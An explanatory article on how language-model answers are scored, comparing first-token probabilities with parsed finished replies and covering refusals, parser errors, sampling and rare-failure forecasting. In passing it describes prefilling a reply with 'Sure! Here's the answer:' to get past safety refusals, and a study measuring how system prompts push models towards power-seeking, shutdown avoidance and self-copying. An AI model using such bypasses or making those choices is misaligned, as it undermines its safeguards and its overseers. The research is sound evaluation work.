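# When a language model's first answer token and its finished answer disagree

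## How a model's answer is produced and scored

A large language model is a program that takes any piece of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Chat assistants write their replies by repeating this calculation. Researchers who want to know how a model answers a question in an exam, an opinion survey or a safety test can either read the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it writes anything, or let it write a reply and read that. The two methods sometimes give different answers for the same model and question because of how a model writes.

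### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. As Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, software then picks one token, adds it to the prompt and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probabilities at each step depend on all the preceding text, including what the model has already written.

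Decoding is the rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.08 comes up about eight times in a hundred. A setting called temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. Values below 1 concentrate it on the most probable tokens, values above 1 flatten it, and zero amounts to greedy decoding. Sometimes the choice of decoding rule hardly matters for the first token. For example, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it, a model tuned to follow instructions, puts 0.995 of its probability on a single opening token.

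Scoring software mostly works with log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has −4.61. The probability of a string of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and long products become too small for a computer to handle accurately. Logarithms avoid this by turning the product into a sum.

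### Four readouts

A readout is a procedure that turns a model's probabilities or text into one recorded answer. Four are in common use.

The cheapest is the first-token score. The evaluator shows the model a question with lettered options, runs it once, and looks only at the position where the response would begin. The software compares the probabilities of the permitted letters and records the highest:

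recorded answer = the option *a* in {A, B, C, D} with the largest p(*a* | prompt)

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) compares this formula with the one for greedy decoding. Both take the maximum next-token probability, over the whole vocabulary for greedy decoding and over only the permitted answers for the first-token score. Spacing also matters, because a letter with a space before it is usually a different token from the bare letter. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) tested both ways of handling that space. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that those tests found accuracy changes of up to 11% and changes in the ranking of models.

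An evaluator can instead score the whole text of each option. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a set of graduate mathematics questions, give the formula for an option *y* of *n* tokens after a prompt *x*:

L(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The option with the largest L wins. Each extra token can only lower the sum, which favours short options, so Raimondi and colleagues divide by the number of tokens. This can change the winner. For example, a two-token option with token probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 has a raw sum of −2.30, and beats a four-token option with probabilities 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which has a sum of −2.74. After dividing by the number of tokens, the scores are −1.15 and −0.68, so the longer option wins. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and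 colleagues (2026) compare two other corrections. One divides by the number of characters. The other subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that an option gains no advantage from being a common phrase.

Parsing the generated text means letting the model write a reply and then finding the answer in it with a pattern-matching rule, a trained classifier or a judge model (a second language model that does the grading). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a typical rule, which takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid letter and otherwise searches the lines backwards for a letter standing alone. On the reply "A possible answer could be C", an example from Cappelletti and colleagues, that rule would record A because it is the first character. Parsers therefore need checking against human readers. When Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer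 is C*, checked parsers on survey answers, a simple letter search was right on 55% of responses and a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies on 99%. The choice of rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three extraction rules over the same replies to school mathematics problems and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

The last readout also parses text, but the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The prompt specifies a fixed place for the answer, such as the last line, and the parser ignores the rest. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* points out that first-token probabilities do not measure this answer, because the model has not yet written the reasoning that the answer depends on. This readout takes the most computation, and it fails if a length limit cuts the reply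 short. In Verma's test, with its reasoning mode on and a 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B used every token on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

### Why letter scoring became standard

The practice of comparing the probabilities of answer letters goes back to MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They chose not to grade generated text because the field had no agreed way to do so. Instead, they ended each prompt with "Answer: ", often after a few solved examples, and took the most probable of the four letters as the model's prediction. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so a letter was the natural continuation of such a prompt.

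Under those conditions the method worked well. When Hugging Face compared scoring code in 2023, LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 on MMLU by comparing letter probabilities and 0.637 by generating a letter. Scoring whole option strings gave 0.488. Nearly equal totals can hide differences on single questions, but these results give no sign that comparing letter probabilities was misleading for models of that kind.

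Researchers have also used letter scoring for opinion surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. These questions have no right answer, and the researchers wanted to compare each model's spread of opinion with the spread among human respondents. They could get a model's spread on a question from a single run by taking the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaling them to add up to 1. They ignored every other way the reply might begin.

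Developers were meanwhile tuning models for conversation, and a conversational model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang and colleagues found that first-token scores and finished text often disagreed in chat models of that generation. By 2024, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had switched its MMLU evaluation to scoring the letter that the model generates as text, as it explained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).

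Companies that sell hosted models also often withhold the probabilities, so those models have to be scored on their written answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, had to leave GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its probability comparison for this reason. A single results table can therefore mix scoring methods. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by option likelihood and closed ones by parsing their answers. The 1.5-point gap they report between Qwen3-Coder 30B (89.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.9%) is small enough that it could come from the difference in scoring.

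### A worked example

Suppose a survey question offers the answers A, B and C, and a chat model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply. The numbers are invented.

| First token | Probability | Log-probability | Share among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.55 | −0.60 | – |
| I | 0.30 | −1.20 | – |
| C | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.53 |
| A | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.13 |

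The first-token score is C, but the most probable token is "Sure". This makes the score a forced read, meaning a first-token score taken where the model was about to write something else. The probabilities of the three permitted letters add up to 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.15, which is called the option mass. Dividing C's probability by the option mass (renormalising) gives 0.08 / 0.15 = 0.53, which looks like a moderate preference for C even though the read is forced. The item would also lower the model's commitment rate, the share of items on which its most probable first token is a permitted answer.

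The finished reply depends on text the model has not yet generated. Suppose that four in five replies opening with "Sure" choose A and the rest choose C, that every reply opening with "I" continues "I don't have personal opinions" and declines, and that replies opening with a letter keep that answer. Sampling many replies would then give A in 0.44 + 0.05 = 49% of cases, C in 0.11 + 0.08 = 19%, B in 2% and a refusal in 30%. But if all the "Sure" replies chose C, then C would lead with 63% and the first-token score would have been right. The table of first tokens is the same in both cases. A low option mass means that the score is based on a small share of the first-token probability, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

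Real cases can be far more extreme. Guo and colleagues showed the model Qwen3-4B a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. On one item, the model gave nearly all its probability to the letter A, which answered the quoted question, and a total of about 5 × 10⁻¹² to the five numbers. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to 1 still produces a forecast that looks ordinary. When the model could write freely, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line.

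Option mass also varies widely between models and prompts. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study that asked models to choose a number, found that the probability of opening with a valid number ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1 across the tuned models and prompts it kept for analysis. Some evaluators overlook the possibility that a model opens with something other than an option. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, compares the first generated token with the most probable option and treats the comparison as relevant only at temperatures above zero. That is correct if the most probable token is always an option, but in the table above it is "Sure", so the first generated token and the most probable option differ at temperature zero too.

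One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. Cappelletti and colleagues insert an answer stem such as "The correct option is:", so that a letter naturally follows. They took the technique from attacks on safety training, in which the attacker starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" to avoid a refusal. The stem usually raises the option mass, but the model is then continuing an opening it might not have written itself.

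### Three kinds of disagreement

The mismatch rate is the share of items on which the first-token score and the finished answer differ for any reason. It combines three quite different events.

In many cases the model began with "Sure" or a sentence of explanation instead of an answer, and first-token scoring assigned it a letter anyway. Another example is "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. In these cases the model gave no early answer for the later text to contradict.

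A reversal is a response that opens with one verdict and concludes with another. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports reversals in judge models choosing between two responses, X and Y. The judge opened with X, then reasoned its way to Y. Reversals can occur even when a model has a high commitment rate. Phi-3.5-mini opened with a verdict on 97% of pairs but reversed in about 5% of the cases checked.

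A refusal contains no substantive answer to compare. Wang and colleagues found that models refuse either by choosing an option marked "Refused" or by declining in their own words. Santurkar and colleagues measured refusal only as the probability of the "Refused" letter relative to the other letters, so their figures would not include refusals written in prose. In the worked example, that would omit 30% of the replies, and in a safety test those replies may matter most.

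### Changing the readout and changing the question

Comparisons between "multiple choice" and "free text" often change both the readout, which is how the evaluator records the answer, and the format, which is the task the model is given. An evaluator can change the readout alone by keeping the prompt the same. Removing the options, for example, changes the format, because the model must then answer in its own words.

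*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) changes both the question format and the scoring method. It uses questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. On the lettered version, it records the most probable next token and counts a refusal if that token is not a letter from A to D. On the open-ended version, it samples up to 256 tokens and searches them for refusal phrases. Refusals nearly disappear on the lettered version. The letters may well suppress them, but a reply that opened with "B" and then declined would also count as an answer. Reading the completed replies to the lettered questions would distinguish these two explanations.

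*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on BBQ, a test of social bias. Across the five models, 94.3% of answers were safe in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the change of grader.

Comparisons are cleaner when the questions stay in lettered form. On one cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by log-probabilities and 85.9% by generated text. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other, because the two models' scores differ in opposite directions.

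Even with lettered questions, the prompt's format can greatly change the score. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in several formats. Letter scoring gave 75.8% on a plain prompt with five solved examples, but 21.1% when the question was inside a chat template, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A chat template is the set of markers that separthe user's turn from the model's. Generated answers with a chat template scored 77.2%, so the model still had the knowledge, and letter scoring failed because it checked for a letter where the model was not about to write one. The gap between letter scoring with a template and generated answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, and Verma did not establish why.

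## The case for reading the finished text

People who use a chat model read and act on its replies, and they don't see the probabilities behind the first word. On this view the finished text is the model's behaviour, and a score that ignores the text can report an answer the model never gave. In the worked example above, the score was C although the model was about to write "Sure".

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, argue for reading the finished text because it matches how people ordinarily use chat models. People seldom give a model lettered options or solved examples, and they usually want an explanation along with the answer. The text is also the only output evaluators can use when the developers of a hosted model withhold its probabilities.

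The forecasting task that Guo and colleagues studied shows that a forced read can be no more informative than guessing. In 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter answering the quoted question, and it was never one of the permitted numbers. The researchers also tested whether the rescaled number probabilities gave higher forecasts to questions that the reader went on to answer correctly. Three Qwen3 models averaged an AUC of 0.49, and guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure.

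Other forced reads can carry information, even though they describe the model's reply poorly. When Guo and colleagues asked the same models whether their own answers were true, the models again gave "True" and "False" together almost no probability. Yet comparing those two probabilities predicted whether the answers were correct, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on trivia questions.

### The founding study

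In February 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how far a model's first answer token and its finished answer diverge. The six chat models they tested were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used MMLU and 414 questions on public issues from the Pew survey set, leaving out those about the respondent's personal circumstances. They asked each Pew question ten times, with its options in different orders.

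The instructions came in four versions. The loosest asked the model to select one option. A stricter one told it to give only a single letter, and the strictest to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed a mock question with placeholder options, followed by "Answer: C".

To build the classifier that read the opinion replies, the researchers labelled 2,070 replies from five of the models and kept a fifth for testing. The classifier's 99% accuracy matters because a simple letter search was right on only 25% of Llama 2 7B's replies and would have created many false mismatches. The 99% figure is limited, however, because all the labelled replies came from the "only give a single letter" instruction, and the researchers accepted either option as correct when a reply chose two.

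On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate for the Llama 2 models fell with size, from 66.2% at 7B to 13.3% at 70B. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but even an explicit instruction to start with a letter did not remove it.

Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch, but a considerable share had other causes. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. When a model refuses in prose, its first token is usually not an option letter, so first-token scoring takes whichever letter had the highest probability. The item then counts as a mismatch unless that letter stands for "Refused".

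When the prompt included the mock example "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's highest-scoring letter at the first token about 85% of the time, against 32.1% under the strictest instruction. Wang and colleagues think the model was following the literal pattern of C straight after "Answer:". The finished answers were spread much more evenly. Under greedy decoding, a reply that opened with C would normally keep that answer, so on many questions the model was probably about to write something other than a letter. The example would then have affected only how the remaining probability was divided among the letters. The example could also affect the finished answers. When the researchers changed it to "Answer: A/B/C", both the finished answers and the first-token scores moved towards A and B.

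MMLU has correct answers, which makes it possible to compare accuracy as well as agreement. These results use the instruction to give only a single letter:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
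| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Every model scored higher when its answer was read from the finished text rather than the first token, and the gap was largest for the two models whose first token and text disagreed most often. This was true even though Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its text score there was zero.

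The two readings of Mistral 7B v0.1 differed on 15.1% of questions, but their accuracies were only 0.8 points apart because most of the differences cancelled out. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern across ten models and three tests. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the chat model Vicuna-7B scored 22.3% by generated text and 20.1% by letter probabilities, but the two methods chose the same option only 50.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the prompt, since Lyu and colleagues added "The correct answer is" before reading the letter probabilities.

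Lyu and colleagues treat low agreement with the generated answer as a sign that a scoring method is unreliable. That assumes the generated answer is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. The accuracy gap is better evidence because it compares both readings with an outside standard.

All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier. Their mismatch rates show that the problem can be severe, but they are not estimates for current models.

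### Reworded and reordered questions

The finished text's answer also changes less than the first token's when an evaluator makes irrelevant changes to the question. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested this on MMLU with Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Google's Gemma 7B. They introduced typos, swapped letters within words, swapped words and reordered the options. They used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if it is split evenly between two options.

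When the options were reordered, Llama 2 7B's answers had an entropy of 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by text. With typos, the figures were 0.63 and 0.40. Gemma and Llama 2 13B showed similar gaps. Mistral, which had the lowest mismatch rate of the four, was about equally stable under both readings. The researchers also added three options to each question, "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know", which changed up to 70% of the first-token answers in the Llama 2 and Gemma models and far fewer of the text answers.

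Refusals could explain some of the text's stability, but not all of it. A model that refuses every version of a question is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 moral-scenario questions, so it showed no bias towards any letter there. But Gemma rarely gave an answer outside the options, and its text was still more stable than its first-token scores when the options were reordered (0.56 against 0.87, where lower is more stable).

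Another possible explanation is that the researchers were reading the wrong token. Gemma often began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the letter came later. *Look at the Text* also reports scores from Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second. These were slightly more stable than the first-token scores but still less stable than the text. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the text was also less biased towards particular letters than first-token scores that had been statistically corrected for that bias.

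### The parser can be wrong

Extracting an answer from the text introduces errors of its own. *Look at the Text* reports the same first-token accuracy for Llama 2 7B on MMLU as the earlier study, 34.9%, but a text accuracy of 43.1% instead of 41.0%. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several readouts with human readers. It ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU, and four people labelled the answers in 1,000 of the replies. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers.

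| Readout | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8B version | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

First-token scores agreed least with the human readers in every format where the researchers could use them, which supports reading the text. But the parsers did worst when the models wrote freely or reasoned first. When the eight models reasoned first, their average accuracy was 57.6% by pattern matching and 65.8% by xFinder. The 8.2-point difference comes entirely from the parser and is larger than the gap between text and first-token accuracy for any model in the founding study.

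The problem persists in newer models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) graded 36 models on 15 tests and told each to end with "Final answer:". Pattern matching understated Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice accuracy by 23.8 points and lowered its rank by about 18 places. Only half a point of this came from replies in which the pattern found no answer. The rest came from replies in which it found an answer but the comparison with the correct option failed. Gemma-3 27B lost no points under the same rules, so a parser can make one model look worse than another for reasons unrelated to their ability.

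Some parsers even record answers that the model did not give. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, chooses an option at random if neither its main pattern nor its other fallback rules find an answer. Like a forced read, this records a choice that appears nowhere in the reply. The main pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, so many more of their replies went to the fallback rules.

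Defenders of the text can reply that people can find and fix these errors by reading a sample of the replies. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) reports such a check, in which parsers built on a language model were right 95–99% of the time, depending on the task. The check answers the objection if evaluators repeat it for each new model and prompt, since a parser that works on one model's style may fail on another's.

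### One reply is one sample

An evaluator who reads a single sampled reply may miss what the model often does. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label.

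Larsen then compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label. A single reply agreed with it 92.5% of the time overall, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. The disagreement was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89.3% were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Between 5% and 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences between runs and to inconsistent grading, so not all of the measured instability comes from the models.

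Greedy decoding makes replies more repeatable, but it hides less likely ones. This is a particular problem when testing unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific information from a model. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that single greedy outputs falsely indicated success. *Leak@k* (2025) describes how, once sampling produces the first token of a sensitive fact, the tokens that complete the fact become much more probable. A greedy reply may never include that first token, so a test can miss a fact that a user may eventually see by asking repeatedly.

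An evaluator can sample several replies to each prompt and report how often each answer occurs. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and ten when combining results across temperatures. That is enough to find the usual answer but not a rare one. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chance that ten independent samples all miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An evaluator who cares about such rare behaviour would have to read about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

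### Replies that assert two things

Even a complete reply may contain more than one answer. In the original study, one model answered a question about foreign views of the United States with "C. A little more positively or D. A lot more positively", and the annotator labeled it both C and D.

Graders need a rule for replies that give more than one answer, and published rules differ. The grading prompt in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instructs the grader to accept a later answer if it explicitly replaces an earlier one, and to return "undetermined" if the grader can't establish a single final answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how models word their replies, separates unresolved contradictions from hedging and from mistakes the model corrects. Its example of a contradiction is a reply that identifies a person as number 4 in a list and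 then concludes "therefore, the fifth".

Replies are hardest to score when the reasoning supports one answer and the last line gives another. In one reply collected by Molfese and colleagues, the explanation was that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but the last line was "Answer: B. Africa". Their human readers classed such replies as having no valid answer. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning* prompts its grader to ignore the reasoning, so that grader would record Africa. Both rules apply to the finished text but give different results, so an evaluator has to say which one applies.

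Automatic answer extractors handle self-contradictory replies badly. Molfese and colleagues built a test with 1,000 replies whose conclusion contradicted their reasoning and 1,000 that argued for several answers. The 8B version of xFinder classified only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. Extractors can also miss corrections. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, a check of 100 extracted answers found one clear error, which occurred because the extractor missed a revision in the middle of the reply. Overall accuracy was 98–99%, but an extractor that misses reversals could still distort a comparison of first and finished answers, because reversals are the cases in which the two differ.

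### Matching free answers to a reference

Evaluators can avoid answer letters by letting the model answer in its own words, but correct answers are then harder to recognise because their wording varies. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a rule that required an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. A looser rule, which only checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, rejected 19 of the correct answers but also accepted 2 of 26 wrong ones.

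Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, use a language model to read the finished text. The model under test answers the question without seeing the options. A second model receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself, only decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

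On difficult mathematics questions, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97 with exact software checks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 when it was given the correct answer and 0.72 when it was not. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring of the same model reached 0.26, mostly because the model picked correct options for questions it could not answer without them. On science and general-knowledge questions, the best matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that graders with a reference answer did well on multiple-choice replies. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen-3 14B graded 95.3% of replies correctly, against 68.0% for pattern matching.

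Matching answers the objection about parsers well, but it applies to fewer questions. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions because they were too vague or had several correct answers without the options. They also did not test whether a model could pass by giving a vague reply or several answers at once. Their questions had no options, so the results do not show which way of reading a model's answer to a lettered question is right. Opinion surveys have no correct answer to match, so the evaluator still has to decide what each reply asserts.

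## The case for reading the probabilities

An evaluator who samples replies needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. If a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 100,000 times, the evaluator needs about 300,000 replies for the same chance of seeing one. The chance that 1,000 sampled replies include at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If users sent the request a million times, the model would give about ten harmful replies.

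An evaluator who knows what wording to look for can calculate how likely the model is to write it, without sampling. One run over the prompt and the wording gives the probability of each token in the wording, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that the model would write exactly that text.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures that their tests had not yet produced. They call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Many prompts that look safe in a test have a small chance of producing the behaviour, so it becomes likely to appear once the model has answered enough of them. If 100,000 prompts each have a chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour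 is 63%.

Much of the risk often comes from a few of the worst prompts, so the researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to forecast how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. If *p* is the largest elicitation probability expected among *n* prompts, then −log *p* should shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. −log *p* then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a ratio of two-thirds. Applying that ratio twice more gives 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

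Jones and colleagues estimated this factor from the ten highest probabilities in each test set. They prompted Claude models for instructions for 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions for each substance. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure the developer. Across all the test sizes, this method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

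The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words, so the researchers also sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts still worked fairly well, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's chance of producing the keyword would exceed one half. But sampling takes much more compute than reading probabilities, and testing 10,000 prompts this way took about a million replies.

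They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how each one changed the model's answers to two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to choose the misaligned option were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The researchers warn that answers to these questions may not match what the model does in open-ended situations. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, an assumption that may not hold if attackers adapt.

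An evaluator can use token probabilities without fixing the wording of the answer in advance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for harmfulness, which depends on the whole reply, by using importance sampling. The evaluator steers a copy of the model towards harmful replies, samples from the copy, and corrects for the steering. If the copy writes a harmful reply with probability 1 in 1,000 and the original writes it with probability 1 in 10 million, that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful reply. The evaluator still reads the finished text to decide whether a reply is harmful, and uses the token probabilities to estimate how common harmful replies are.

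### Asking a model and measuring it

For common answers, reading the probabilities mainly improves precision. If 53% of a model's replies choose C, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. When the model opens with its answer, a single run gives the 53% and the share for every other option.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) avoids the random draw but discards how strongly the model favours an answer, because a model that gives A a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both write A. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, cites a true/false example in which moving from temperature 1 to zero raised the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4. Those figures fit a model whose chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. These chances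 have a variance of 1/12, and greedy decoding raises it to 1/4 by rounding each chance to 0 or 1. The paper also cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero still produced 80 different replies.

Another argument for reading the probabilities is that a model may be worse at answering questions about language than at using it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model has learned about English. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The other way is to quote the fragment and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

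They tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"

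With a few exceptions, the direct measurement did best. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it fails a question about that rule. They compare this to the linguistic distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. People can recover from a slip if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so in Katzir's view its errors show what it lacks.

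Hu and Levy's study supports first-token scoring less than its title suggests, because they scored both methods by probability. In the question version, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or "1" and "2". They found a difference between two ways of querying the model, but did not compare first tokens with finished answers. A lettered exam question resembles their question version, since the model has to name an option instead of continuing the text. Their argument therefore favours scoring the text of each option, but this did worse than letter scoring when Hugging Face tried both on LLaMA-65B.

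### First-token confidence as a sign of error

Probabilities can also help to predict which answers are wrong. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions, 1,000 from each of two sets. They took the 100 most probable tokens at the point where the answer begins, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed

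confidence = 1 − *H* / log 100

where *H* is the entropy of those probabilities. Confidence is 1 if a single token has all the probability, 0.85 if two tokens share it equally, and 0 if all 100 do.

This score predicted correct answers with an average AUC of 0.820. Sampling ten more replies and measuring how many agreed in meaning gave 0.793 and required about eleven times as much computation for generation. The difference in AUC was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, which suggests that the score did about as well as sampling. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave 0.700.

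Gabriel and Wang looked for the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", so their score depends on the model's text to show where the answer starts. The score also cannot detect a false answer that the model gives with high probability. They tested only short answers.

Longer answers can still go wrong after a correct first token. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, edited models' internal states to strengthen the first token of the correct answer. In most of the models, the edit put the right token first for most of the failed questions, but most of the full answers were still wrong. They had first checked that the models' correct replies began with the answer, and at least 96% did in their eight main models. They put three solved examples in each prompt because some models otherwise tended to start with other words.

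### When the first token is not an answer

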